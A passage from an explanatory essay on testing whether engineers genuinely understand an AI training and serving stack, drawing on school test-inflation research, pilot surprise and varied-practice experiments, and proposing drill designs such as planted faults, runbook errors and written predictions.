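None of the later studies shows how much of the gap comes from effort. Reardon and colleagues name differing motivation as one possible reason state trends vary more than NAEP trends, but they don't measure motivation. A second test that pupils do care about would help separate effort from learning.

Phelps also relies on low-stakes tests when they support him. He cites studies in which pupils did better on NAEP where schools set a graduation exam, as evidence that stakes can improve learning. He may be right, and the Kentucky results are consistent with this, since stakes could have improved reading a little while inflating the state scores a lot. But if he accepts NAEP results as evidence of those benefits, it is hard for him to dismiss them when they don't match a gain on a high-stakes test.

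### From classrooms to an empty cluster

The invented team's drill is much more predictable than any of these state tests. States replace many of their questions each year, and teachers have to guess from past papers what will come up, whereas the eight engineers know the whole task in advance. Their drill is more like the tests in Cannell's study, where schools reused the same questions and supervised their own pupils, so the inflation could be much larger than 0.05 standard deviations. The engineers can also coach themselves, for example by preparing for the referee's fixed list of requests.

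Rebuild drills can also create pressure to inflate results, and Phelps's point about formal stakes makes this more worrying for a company. The school officials Cannell described inflated results on tests that carried no official reward, apparently because good results made them look good. A manager who shows the board a chart of rebuild times falling from nine days to two has the same motive.

The size of the effect does not carry over to rebuild drills, and neither does the method, at least in the form researchers use for schools. A state's NAEP result comes from well over a thousand pupils, and even that is too few to reliably detect an average-sized gap in one state. If engineers' scores varied as much as pupils' do, the average of eight engineers would typically be off by about 0.35 standard deviations by chance, seven times the gap that reardon and colleagues found. A rebuild also gives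 only one result for the whole team, and the invented team has only five rounds. Small amounts of inflation would be undetectable in such data, but a large gap would be obvious without statistical analysis, for example if a team rebuilt an empty cluster in two days and then needed eight days for a half-broken one.

There is also no independent test like NAEP for rebuilding training stacks. A company would have to make its own second test, keep it out of the engineers' preparation and persuade them to try as hard on it as on the first. It would also have to want to know whether its scores were inflated. Cech reports that state officials often rebuffed Koretz and other scholars who asked to check this for state test scores, and Koretz thought politics was the reason so few people had done such studies. A company's managers and board may also prefer not to check once they have announced an improvement.

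The 1991 experiment is a more practical model for a single company, since it needed only one district and a test that the district had stopped using. The invented company could drop the empty-cluster drill for two years, train its engineers on other losses and then bring the drill back without warning. Phelps's objection would apply here too. If the rebuild took six days instead of two, the team might have forgotten a rehearsed procedure, or the stack might have changed so much that nobody could have rebuilt it faster.

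## Evidence from pilot training: rehearsed emergencies and surprise

A company that suspects its engineers have merely rehearsed a drill has no second test like NAEP to check them against. Aviation has something close to one, because researchers can use a flight simulator to give pilots an emergency in the form they have practised and then in another form, and see who copes.

Pilots are good subjects because they rehearse so much. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they routinely practise engine failures, fires, loss of cabin pressure and other major malfunctions, but the crises behind several fatal accidents around 2010 were highly unusual. Crews can also mishandle familiar emergencies. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*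 recounts how, when Colgan Air Flight 3407 stalled unexpectedly in 2009, the crew instead raised the nose by pulling back on the controls, overrode the automatic safety system and crashed in New York State.

### Practised emergencies in an unfamiliar form

In 2013 Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published a test of 18 working Boeing 747 pilots. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, says that all 18 responded correctly to emergencies that matched those they had practised in training. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in circumstances that training does not normally use, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

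Every pilot handled the familiar versions correctly, so an airline could not have used those results to identify the pilots who would struggle with the unfamiliar ones. Similarly, the invented company could not use a two-day rebuild to compare its teams.

Casner calls emergency drills "predictable exercises in which people know exactly what's coming and when". Geven adds that they leave out recognising an emergency in its many possible forms, a skill people have to learn. The invented team's drill also omits this recognition step.

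Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues (2014) found similar trouble in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, which mainly tested which computer models of a stall were good enough for training. They also surprised 45 airline pilots, all qualified on the Boeing 737, with a stall in a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) simulator. The researchers had briefed the pilots on the recommended recovery, whose main step is to hold the nose down until the stall warning stops. They then presented an approach to Reagan National Airport as a chance to get familiar with the simulator. At 2,100 feet, a 74-knot tailwind built up within five seconds, and the aircraft stalled.

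All 45 pilots recovered, but only 10 strictly followed the procedure, and only 19 held the nose down until the warning stopped. One pilot kept saying "get the nose down" while failing to do it. He banked to 73 degrees and lost 1,700 feet, having started about 1,950 feet above the ground. Afterwards he said he had known what to do but could not make himself do it. He could state the right step, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain his failure.

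The figure of 10 in 45 probably exaggerates the effect of surprise alone. The scoring was so strict that a pilot who used the rudder pedals too much failed even if everything else was right. The surprise also seems to have come before the pilots practised any stalls in the study. And the recommended procedure was new. Pilots had spent years learning to add thrust and lose as little height as possible, and Schroeder and colleagues concluded that training still had to undo that habit. An engineer who has rehearsed a restore with an old checkpoint format might likewise fall back on it under pressure, even after reading the notice about the new one.

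After practice, the average pilot met the desired standard when the researchers announced the stall beforehand. So the pilots could learn the procedure, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from practice and how much from the warning.

### The same stall, expected and unexpected

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, designed their experiment to isolate the effect of surprise. They point out that Casner's team had not reported checking whether its pilots were surprised, and that the FAA study did not compare its stall with an expected version.

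Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from eight dangerous situations, including four stalls. They repeated the last stall until they could lower the nose quickly and firmly enough. Each pilot then faced another stall twice, once with a warning and once without, and half faced the unannounced one first. To create the surprise, the researchers told the pilot that the next part of the session would be about visual and balance illusions. Just as the stall began, they asked the pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle levers.

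The researchers scored four parts of the recovery, such as whether the pilot began by lowering the nose. No pilot got more parts right when surprised than when warned. Six of the 20 pilots got the same number right, six got one fewer, three got two fewer and five got three fewer, for a total of 27 fewer out of a possible 80. They had practised the recovery in the same session, so they had little time to forget it.

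Landman and colleagues explain the result in terms of frames, the structures of linked knowledge and procedures that people use to interpret a situation. A pilot who expects an illusion has to abandon that frame before the stall procedure comes to mind. One pilot said he'd had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch". An engineer who has decided that Palcuie's graph shows rising demand would have to make a similar switch before she thought of the cache.

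Part of the drop may have come from distraction, because the surprised pilots were looking away from their instruments when the stall began. The training was also short, and some pilots made mistakes even with a warning. The researchers accept that fully proficient pilots might cope better with surprise. Although surprise made the pilots follow the rehearsed procedure less accurately, all 20 recovered without coming near a critical safety limit.

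### Practising failures that vary

If surprise and unfamiliar circumstances cause the trouble, airlines could include them in training. TU Delft's *Unpredictable training better prepares pilots for emergencies* (2019), a report on Annemarie Landman's doctoral research, gives two reasons why they often don't. Many companies have only a few scenarios, and pilots tell each other what is in the training. A failure meant to test diagnosis may therefore surprise only the first crews to meet it. The same would happen if a company gave one hidden fault to several engineering teams in turn. TU Delft adds that predictable scenarios are a good basis for practice and that tests have to use them, because everyone must take the same test.

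Psychologists distinguish several ways to make practice less predictable. In variable practice, the details change from one attempt to the next, so learners can find out which features matter. Mixing different kinds of problem creates contextual interference. A pupil who does ten subtractions in a row can stop looking at the sign, but mixing in additions makes the pupil choose the method each time. An instructor can also withhold information about what is coming. All three make the learner do more work during practice, so they would tend to slow it down.

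Landman and five colleagues combined the three in an experiment published in 2018. They assigned 20 airline pilots to two groups of ten, mostly at random, but moved three pilots to balance the groups' experience. The simulator behaved like a light twin-propeller aircraft, which few of the pilots knew well. When one engine fails, the other pushes the aircraft to one side and makes it roll. The pilot can counter this with the control surfaces on the wings and tail, but these become less effective as the aircraft slows and cannot hold it below about 80 knots. Reducing power on the working engine helps because it makes the thrust less uneven.

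Each pilot practised for about half an hour, flying six take-offs with an engine failure, four low passes over a runway with a rudder failure and four more with an engine failure. The varied group flew these in mixed order, with changes in the timing, the wind and the size or side of the failure. Before each pair of runs, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong, and after the first run the researchers told them what had failed and how to respond. The predictable group practised one kind of failure at a time, mostly in exact repeats, and knew beforehand what would fail and how to respond.

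During practice, the varied group took longer to name the fault. The difference was clear in both blocks of rudder failures, but only in the first of the two blocks of engine failures on the low passes. Too few pilots in the predictable group named the fault on take-off to allow a comparison. The predictable group was unsurprisingly quicker, because its pilots already knew which fault to expect.

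The main test took place at a different airport. The right engine gradually lost more than half its thrust during take-off, the left one briefly faltered, and the rudder lost most of its effect as the pilot flew back alongside the runway. Both groups had practised managing uneven thrust, but not landing with this combination of faults. To land safely, the pilots had to foresee how slowing down would affect their control of the aircraft.

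| Result in the surprise test | Varied practice | Predictable practice | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.002 |
| Throttle on the good engine when speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% | 0.010 |
| Share of the last stage flown with uneven throttle that helped | 46% | 18% | 0.040 |
| How easy pilots found the events to understand (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.10 | 0.011 |
| How surprised pilots were (1–5) | 2.50 | 3.10 | 0.019 |
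| Time to name the engine failure | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds | 0.700 |
| Time to name the rudder failure | 10.9 seconds | 24.1 seconds | 0.148 |

Eight pilots in the predictable group failed to land on the runway. Four came down elsewhere and four lost control in the air. Three of that group added power when the aircraft stopped responding to the controls, which made the problem worse. Two used uneven throttle only in the wrong direction. They had learned that the throttles mattered but apparently had not learned why.

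The groups didn't differ reliably in how fast they named the faults in this test. The rudder comparison is especially weak because only 12 pilots named that fault at all. The advantage of varied practice appeared in how pilots handled the faults, so a test that measured only diagnosis could have missed it.

### What the control tests rule out

The varied group might have contained better pilots, or pilots who had got used to being surprised, so Landman's team ran two further tests to check.

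In one test, every pilot landed in a crosswind with the rudder fixed in place, once before the practice session and once after. The pilots knew about the fault in advance, so this tested how well they handled the aircraft. Both groups flew more smoothly the second time, by about the same amount.

In the other test, the airspeed indicator began to read further and further below the true speed. This surprised both groups but was unrelated to uneven thrust. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the problem and the predictable group 136, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.262). The difference was much smaller than the gap in the landings, though with nine usable results in each group, the test could have missed a moderate advantage.

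The two tests suggest that varied practice taught the pilots something about uneven thrust and speed but did not make them better at dealing with surprises in general. If the same is true of engineers, practice on varied faults in the data pipeline might not prepare them for a fault in the key–value cache.

The experiment leaves some doubt about which part of the practice made the difference. It combined mixed order, changing details and missing information, and any one of them could have produced most of the benefit. The varied group also had to speed up halfway through each low pass, so these pilots may have felt how speed changes the controls, which they needed to know for the landing. Three of them also briefly lost control of the aircraft's roll during practice and may have learned from the scare, although the difference in landings remained statistically significant without them.

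Each group also had only ten pilots, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference in successful landings runs from 27 to 87 percentage points. This is good evidence that varied practice helped these pilots in this test, but little evidence of how much it would help others. The test also took place in the same session as the practice, so we don't know whether the advantage would have lasted until the next annual check.

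### Results that temper the case for variety

Other changes to the way pilots practise have made less difference. *Negative transfer of training* (2022) reports a simulator study of 40 commercial pilots who practised stall recoveries for 30 minutes. Some aviation experts had worried that pilots who deliberately fly past stall alarms in training might learn to ignore alarms. To test this, one group flew the aircraft into each stall, through the alarms, while the other started each exercise with the simulator frozen at the moment when the pilots had to respond.

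Practice improved both groups' recoveries on nearly every measure. The pilots who had flown past the alarms felt more time pressure in two later surprise tests, and there were signs that they recognised stalls better. The groups' performance showed no other significant differences, although the study compared them on many measures. Both groups practised stalls, so the study doesn't directly test variety. It shows that ordinary repetition can be effective, and that an apparently important change in a drill may have little effect on what people can do afterwards.

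Pilots can also rehearse a response to surprise itself. NLR's *Startle Effect Management*, a Dutch study for the European aviation regulator, taught 40 KLM pilots a short technique for regaining their composure and taking stock. They became better at collecting information after an unexpected event, and classroom teaching worked better when the pilots also practised in a simulator. NLR thought they would need more repetition for the effect to last. A rehearsed procedure can therefore help in an unfamiliar situation if it is general enough. But the technique only gets pilots to look at their instruments, and they still have to understand the readings.

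Reviewers have been more enthusiastic about variety than the number of experiments justifies. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* recommends training on varied unexpected scenarios but cites Landman's own work in support. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, reviewed the research for the FAA and concluded that no formal meta-analysis was possible. Without a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, it is hard to say how large the benefit of varied practice is or when it fails to appear.

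Hancock and colleagues make a better argument for variety, based on the design of aircraft. Checklists of the form "if this happens, do that" have been useful, but advanced aircraft, like the invented team's stack, can be in too many states for anyone to write a response to each. But this doesn't show that varied drills are the best way to prepare people for the states that no checklist covers.

### From minutes in a cockpit to days at a cluster

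The pilots in these experiments worked under time pressure and partly by hand, and those in Landman's studies worked alone, but eight engineers with five days can stop, argue, read documentation and try again. Their shock at finding a cluster in an unexpected state would probably wear off within the first hour, so an effect like the one in the 2017 stall experiment should make little difference to how long a rebuild takes. It matters more for an engineer on call, who may have minutes to decide whether to add servers.

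Unfamiliarity doesn't wear off in the same way. If the engineers have never seen a half-broken checkpoint store, then even after they calm down, they still have to work out how it behaves. Experiments often mix surprise with unfamiliarity. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026), for example, used rare, unfamiliar or hard-to-explain events to surprise its pilots. Casner's team changed both what its pilots expected and the circumstances they faced.

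Landman's 2018 experiment is the most relevant to rebuild drills because its control tests partly separate surprise from unfamiliarity. The faulty airspeed indicator surprised both groups, and they coped with it about equally well. The varied group did better when the problem required knowing how thrust, speed and control are related. That knowledge would still be useful on the fourth day of a rebuild, after the surprise has worn off.

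Motor skill is a smaller obstacle to the comparison than it may seem. The two groups had similar handling skills, so something else must explain the landings. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, 2014) also found that pilots who used automation kept their instrument scanning and aircraft control reasonably well. How well they kept the thinking skills needed for manual flight, however, may have depended on how actively they supervised the automation. If engineers are similar, one who approves Claude's repairs without following them could still type quickly in a drill long after she had lost track of how the system works.

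For the invented company, the most useful finding is that the pilots who did better in practice in the 2018 experiment did worse in the test. A manager who had seen only the practice session would have chosen the predictable training, because those pilots named the faults faster, but eight out of ten of them later failed to land on the runway. They were faster because they knew the answer in advance, and much of the invented team's progress from nine days to two has the same cause.

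This makes falling drill times weak evidence of understanding, but slow times aren't necessarily a good sign. A team may be slow because it is working things out or because it is lost, and an observer can't tell which from the time alone. Improvement is stronger evidence when the team couldn't know what was coming. By their second block of engine failures on the low passes, Landman's varied group no longer took significantly longer than pilots who had been given the answer, although the group still knew only that something would fail.

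## Drill tasks that a memorised procedure cannot complete

To test more than memory, the invented company would have to set tasks that engineers can't finish just by following their notes and scripts. Six drill designs could do this, all run in a sealed cluster without AI. Nobody appears to have tried any of them on a training or serving stack, so the evidence comes from other fields.

| Task | What it mainly tests | Evidence |
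|---|---|---|
| Change a constraint | Knowing why the system is built as it is | Partly tested, with aircraft technicians on unfamiliar equipment |
| Plant a fault | Diagnosis | Tested with aircraft technicians |
| Plant an error in the runbook | Knowing why each step is there | Proposal |
| Ask for written predictions | Predicting how the system will behave | Proposal, though teachers ask similar questions about short programs |
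| Ask for a safe change | Changing the system without damaging it | Proposal |
| Question engineers individually | Explanation | Tested with students on their own short programs |

### Changing something the rebuild relies on

The organisers list what the old rebuild depended on, such as the type of chip or a working scheduler, and change or remove one item. Someone outside the team then attempts the task to confirm that it can be solved. The engineers learn of the change when the timed drill begins.

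Suppose the usual chips have 80 gigabytes of memory and training the test model uses 60 gigabytes, 50 for the model and its training records and 10 for the batch of text it is working on. The organisers substitute chips with 40 gigabytes, and the team's script crashes. The runbook's remedy for a memory error is to halve the batch, which frees only 5 gigabytes. An engineer who knows what fills the memory would split the model and its records between two chips, so each chip needs 25 + 10 = 35 gigabytes. She would also expect a slower run, because the chips must now exchange parts of the model at every step.

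The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a milder version of this task to license reactor operators. Its *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* requires a new reactor operator to carry out 11 tasks on plant systems. In four to six of them the normal method doesn't work, for example because equipment fails partway through, and the examiner's instructions must not hint at this. But a written plant procedure has to cover the alternative method, so the operator may only need to recognise the problem and choose the right procedure, which Rasmussen would call rule-based behaviour. The invented company would want a change that no runbook covers.

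A team could still pass by preparation alone if it had scripts ready for every chip the company might supply. Those scripts would be useful in a real loss, but the person running them wouldn't need to know what fills the memory.

### Planting a fault that the runbook does not mention

In a fault-finding drill, the organisers break something, check that the runbook doesn't cover the fault, and leave the team to find it from its effects. If they start from a copy of the production stack instead of an empty cluster, the drill can also reveal that an engineer's understanding of the stack is out of date, which a rebuild rarely does.

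Drill organisers can take many ideas from disaster-recovery practice. A guide from freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, suggests simulating expired certificates, missing credentials and a buggy release that silently corrupts data while the service stays up. In the last case, responders have to work out when the corruption began, because the latest backup may contain it too. On the invented stack, the organisers could damage every checkpoint after the third. A team whose script restores the newest checkpoint would then continue training a damaged model.

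The best evidence for fault-finding tasks comes from the US Air Force. Gott (1995), in *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs*, reports an experiment with 54 technicians who repaired electronics from F-15 fighter jets. Of the 41 less experienced technicians, 18 practised on Sherlock, a computer tutor that simulated the equipment and set hard faults to find, and 23 did not. The other 13 were masters with about ten years in the job. In the main tests, technicians talked an examiner through their search for a fault without touching equipment. They later took a similar test on equipment none of them had seen before.

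| Group | Average scores on two tests with familiar equipment | Average score with unfamiliar equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced, without the tutor | 59 and 58 | 55 |
| Less experienced, with the tutor | 95 and 91 | 82 |
| Masters | 85 and 86 | 91 |

Chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between the two less experienced groups on the unfamiliar equipment (p = 0.006). The tutored technicians scored higher than the masters on the familiar equipment but lower on the unfamiliar equipment, though the second difference could easily be chance in groups this small. Still, a company that tested only familiar faults might have wrongly concluded that a few sessions with a tutor had made apprentices better than people with ten years' experience.

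The less experienced groups took about the same number of steps, so counting steps would not have distinguished them. But the untutored technicians replaced more parts, tested in a less logical order and drew more wrong conclusions from their results. Part of this gap may come from the grading, because Sherlock taught the same principles that the graders looked for.

Teams can get past many planted faults without diagnosing them, by reinstalling one component after another until the symptom goes away. Gott describes swapping parts as essentially what technicians do when they have no productive action left. The organisers can make reinstalling risky, for instance by leaving the only good copy of the data on the machine that a team would be tempted to wipe. They can also grade how the engineers found the fault.

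### A training run that reads its data in the wrong order

In this invented example of a planted fault, the data pipeline stores its training text in 12 files called shards, and the test model takes 1,000 training steps on each. Shards 1 to 9 contain ordinary prose, and shards 10 to 12 contain computer code, which the company deliberately keeps for the end of the run. The run takes 24 hours, or two hours per shard.

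In earlier rounds the files had names like "shard-01" and "shard-02", and the team's script read them in alphabetical order. For this round the organisers drop the zeros. Alphabetical order now puts "shard-10" straight after "shard-1", so the script reads the code far too early:

| Training steps | Correct order | Order in the rebuilt run |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | Shard 1 (prose) | Shard 1 (prose) |
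| 1,001–4,000 | Shards 2–4 (prose) | Shards 10–12 (code) |
| 4,001–9,000 | Shards 5–9 (prose) | Shards 2–6 (prose) |
| 9,001–12,000 | Shards 10–12 (code) | Shards 7–9 (prose) |

No error message appears, because every file exists and the script reads each one once. The only sign of trouble is the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next token and that should fall during training. The organisers give the team a graph of the loss from an earlier, correct run with the same starting values. The rebuilt run follows this curve almost exactly for 1,000 steps, then suddenly diverges from it.

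An engineer who only follows steps might never look at the graph. Both checks in his runbook pass, because training has started and the loss is lower than at the start. The finished model may also pass the referee's fixed list of requests if none of them involves code. freeCodeCamp warns of a similar gap in ordinary recovery tests, which often stop at "restore completed" without checking that the application works.

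If the rules require him to match the reference curve, he restarts the run. Two hours later the loss jumps at the same step. He replaces a machine and loses two more hours. Then he finds a runbook entry for unstable loss, which recommends a lower learning rate (the size of the adjustments training makes to the model). The jump gets smaller, and he reports that the problem is fixed.

An engineer who understands the pipeline first checks where the two curves diverge. Wrong starting values would have made them differ from step 1. Small differences between chips would probably cause a gradual drift. The jump comes exactly where the second shard begins, so she suspects that shard 2 is damaged or that the run is reading other data instead. She also notices a similar jump in the reference curve at step 9,001, where the code begins.

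To find out which suspicion is right, she goes back to the checkpoint from step 1,000 and loads shard 2 by name. The loss should return to the reference curve within minutes if the order is wrong, but not if the shard is damaged. It does return, so she changes the script to take the order from the list that came with the data and resumes from step 1,000, since everything up to there was correct. Before leaving for the night, she writes down that the next jump should come at step 9,001.

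She also asks what else on the stack sorts names alphabetically. The script that picks the newest checkpoint does. It puts "checkpoint-9000" after "checkpoint-12000", so the serving side would have loaded a model that had never been trained on any code.

### Scoring the difference

Graders need a standard they can apply to something they can observe. The NRC tells its examiners not to use "understanding" as a performance standard for critical tasks in a simulator, because they can't measure it objectively there. Each critical task needs a cue, feedback on whether an action has worked, a way to succeed and a measurable standard with a limit. An instruction to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch lacks that limit, since an operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have followed it.

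In the data-order task, the cue is the jump in the loss and the feedback is the curve's return to the reference. The team can succeed because they have the list that came with the data. A suitable time limit for identifying the cause might be eight hours from the jump. Before each test, engineers write in a log what they suspect and what they expect to see, and afterwards they add what they concluded.

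The scores below are for the two engineers above and a third, who noticed that the file names differed from those in his notes, changed them back and couldn't say why this worked. Each line is worth up to two points.

| What graders look for in the log | Lowered the learning rate | Changed the names back | Traced the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the jump and where it begins | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Names causes that fit the evidence | 0 | 0 | 1 |
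| Predicts a result before each test | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Runs a test that separates the likely causes | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Repairs the cause and looks for it elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Explains why the order matters | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total out of 12** | **1** | **2** | **11** |

The third engineer produced a correct training run and would have passed a drill graded only on the result. The best engineer lost a point for missing a third cause that would fit the evidence, a script that resets the learning rate whenever a new shard begins.

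The point values are arbitrary, and nobody has tested this scheme. The graders should at least agree beforehand on what counts as a full answer, including good solutions they wouldn't have chosen themselves, and two of them should score each log separately. Gott's team added a written test partly to limit the examiner's influence and partly because each technician had attempted so few spoken problems.

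A team could prepare for this task by checking the order of its shards in every later drill. That is a sensible habit, but it means the organisers can't use the same fault again to test diagnosis.

### Planting an error in the runbook

Ashraf (2026) notes in *Performance Analysis Technique* that following a procedure rigidly can sometimes prevent workers in high-hazard industries from completing a task. An organiser could therefore alter a step in the runbook and see whether anyone objects. The altered step has to look normal and be wrong only because of how the stack works, since a careful reader could spot a typing mistake without knowing the stack.

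For example, the altered runbook might tell the team to empty the key–value cache on every back end at once before letting users' requests back in. An engineer who knows what the cache does would see that all the machines would then have to reprocess long conversations at the same time, so she would empty the caches a few at a time. Graders would give most credit to an engineer who objects before the step runs and gives the right reason, less to one who works out the problem only after seeing the damage, and none to one who carries on.

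Engineers could also score well by objecting to everything, so the organisers should include some steps that look odd but are correct, such as starting the training monitor before the scheduler, and deduct points for false alarms. Engineers could pass without understanding even more easily by using a program to compare the altered runbook with last round's copy, which would reveal the change in a second. To prevent this, the organisers could write new instructions for a part of the stack that has changed and include the error from the start.

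Unlike the other designs, this one may teach engineers to distrust their runbook and hesitate in a real outage, when following it is usually best. The organisers would need to announce that drill runbooks can contain errors and keep the altered copies away from the real ones. The NRC tells exam authors to check that plant procedures are current, and in its alternate-path tasks the unexpected problem is in the equipment. That may be the safer way to test whether someone can see that a step no longer fits.

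### Asking for predictions before a step runs

Before an important step, everyone stops and writes down what they expect to happen and why, without conferring. The team then runs the step and compares the result with the predictions. Eight engineers can do this in ten minutes, and it gives the organisers eight separate answers to assess instead of the single result they get from the rebuild.

Suppose a user has a conversation of 10,000 tokens with the model and sends a new message of 100 tokens. Before emptying the cache, the organisers ask an engineer to predict how much more text the back end will process for that message. With the cache intact it processes about 100 tokens, and without it about 10,100, roughly a hundred times as many. An engineer who writes "it will be slower" is right, but anybody could have guessed that. Graders should fix a tolerance beforehand, perhaps a factor of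 two, and give no credit for predictions that an outsider with the runbook would get right.

For yes-or-no questions, engineers can give a probability. The Brier score, a standard way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Lower scores are better, so guessing with high confidence tends to worsen the result. But a good score on easy questions means little, and the engineer's reasons must still be graded separately.

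Programming teachers often ask small questions of this kind. *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations using Large Language Models* (2022) describes tracing questions, in which a student reads a short piece of code and works out its output or the final value of a variable. A stack has far more interacting parts than a classroom exercise, so it is unclear whether predictions about it measure understanding as well. Engineers can also memorise what happened last time, so predictions are most useful after the organisers have changed something, such as the length of the conversation or the number of working machines.

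### Asking for a safe change

Once the stack is running, the organisers ask for something new and describe only the goal. The team writes down which components the change will affect, what could break and how to undo it, and then makes the change. Graders test both the new and the existing behaviour, and someone who knows the design judges whether the change fits it. Naur's group B would have passed the behaviour tests but failed the design review.

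The organisers might ask the invented team to double the maximum request length. An engineer could change one number at the front end, try one long request and see it work. But the longest requests would then take up about twice as much room in the cache, so back ends that could hold 100 of them could hold only about 50. If the quota counts requests rather than tokens, each user could also use twice as much computing. Someone who understands the serving stack would raise both points before changing the front end.

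A team could prepare by guessing likely requests and adding a setting for each to its scripts. It could also ask for less than the goal requires, for example by accepting long requests only when the service is quiet. The graders would have to judge whether that was a good compromise or a way to avoid the problem.

This design follows closely from the definition of understanding used here, but it remains a proposal. Research on how programmers understand code doesn't settle how to score such a task. Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, mapped 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019. They found that the designs varied hugely and that there was little basic research on whether the results are comparable. A company should therefore be slow to combine marks for making a change and marks for predictions into a single score for "understanding".

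### Questioning engineers one at a time

Someone who contributes little can go unnoticed in every task so far except the written predictions. Individual interviews can also identify that person, and they let the interviewer follow up on vague answers. The interviewer picks a few components at random, preferably ones the engineer didn't build, and asks why each exists and what would fail without it.

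Evidence for such questions comes from beginners. In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021) questioned students in an open online programming course about small programs they had just submitted. A third struggled to explain their code. Correct answers to well-chosen questions correlated more strongly with success and with staying in the course than submitting a correct program did. This is a correlation among novices, but a company would want this kind of result before relying on interviews.

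According to *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024), students starting a second programming course get simple questions about their own code wrong about as often as complete beginners do. Students who repeatedly answer wrongly also tend to tinker with their programs, much as the untutored technicians swapped parts. Nobody has shown that the same questions work for experienced engineers working on a ten-component stack.

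An interviewer who asks only for definitions will mostly test vocabulary. Schulte's Block Model, which *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) uses to plan questions, separates knowledge of a program's text, its behaviour when it runs and its purpose. For the checkpoint store, the interviewer could ask:

- Which setting controls how often the system saves a checkpoint?
- What happens if a machine fails halfway through a save?
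- Why not save ten times as often?

Someone who remembers the runbook could answer the first question, but the third requires weighing the time spent saving against the work lost in a crash.

Graders can borrow from a classroom exercise in which students explain code in plain English. Researchers have validated a rubric for this exercise and found that students who can say what the code achieves as a whole also tend to write code well. By that standard, "it copies the model to disk every 1,000 steps" is a weaker answer than "it limits how much work we lose in a crash". An engineer whose knowledge has become automatic may struggle to give either kind of answer, so the interviewer should also let her show which variations would be harmless.

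This is the easiest of the six designs to pass by memorising. Two standard questions about each of ten components make 20 answers, which Claude could write and an engineer could learn in an evening. Follow-up questions make memorising harder, especially when they combine components, such as "What would fail without the checkpoint store if the scheduler also kept restarting jobs?"

### Do strange tasks only test cleverness?

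A quick-witted engineer might do well on all of this without knowing much about the company's stack. *The effects of general mental ability and memory on adaptive transfer* (2017) gives this objection some support. Frank and Kluge taught engineering students to operate a simulated waste-water plant and two weeks later gave them a task they hadn't trained for. Among the 33 students analysed, those with higher general mental ability did better. Memory had no detectable effect.

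All 33 participants were novices with the same short training, so differences in ability were easier to see than they would be among people who had run a plant for years. Frank and Kluge also point out that ability alone doesn't qualify anyone to operate a plant, because operators first have to learn how it works.

The company can check each task by giving it to engineers who are about as able as the team but have never worked on the stack. If these outsiders solve seven of ten planted faults and the team solves eight, the tasks mostly measure general skill. If the outsiders solve two and the team still solves eight, most of the team's success must come from what it knows about this system.

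The data-order task might do badly on that check. Alphabetical sorting is a well-known trap, and a good programmer from elsewhere could find it by looking at the list of files. She probably wouldn't know that the company keeps code for the end, so she couldn't say whether the order matters or predict the jump at step 9,001. The task therefore tests knowledge of this particular stack mostly through the predictions and the explanation, and those lines could carry more weight.

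General skill is useful in a real loss too, and the Air Force built Sherlock partly to teach skills that would carry over to other equipment. But a company can't tell whether its engineers still understand their own code from a task that any good programmer could do. The NRC limits this problem by basing its tasks on an analysis of the operator's job. The invented company could similarly take its faults from its own incident records, so that even a strange task concerns something the stack has done or could do.

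### When teams learn the variations

After a few varied drills, the engineers will start to notice patterns in them. Perhaps there is always exactly one fault, usually in the data pipeline, and it appears on the second day. The engineers could then pass a drill by checking the pipeline first.

The NRC requires every simulator scenario in its licensing exams to be new, or altered enough that applicants can't have rehearsed it and won't recognise it from the opening conditions. At least two events must not have appeared in the last two licensing exams at that plant. Over several exams, authors should cover all the major events. Even a large testing programme can't make every event new, though. Authors can repeat events in which operators change the reactor's chain reaction, because there are only a few ways to do it.

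Organisers of a rebuild drill can vary both the number and kind of faults, and sometimes plant none. If a team then "repairs" a healthy component because it expects a fault, it has learned what the organisers usually do rather than how the stack works. It also helps to vary the causes of faults more than their appearances. If the organisers only rename files in a different way each time, the engineers will learn to check file names.

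Varied drills teach teams some things that would help in production, such as that a jump at the start of a shard suggests a data problem. Other lessons, such as that the organisers like to hide things in storage, are useless outside the drill. Varied tasks also take longer to rehearse. Six task designs and ten components give 60 combinations, so a team that spent ten hours preparing an answer to one example of each would need 600 hours. Engineers who did that work themselves would have studied every component through six kinds of task, so the company would have little reason to object to the rehearsal.

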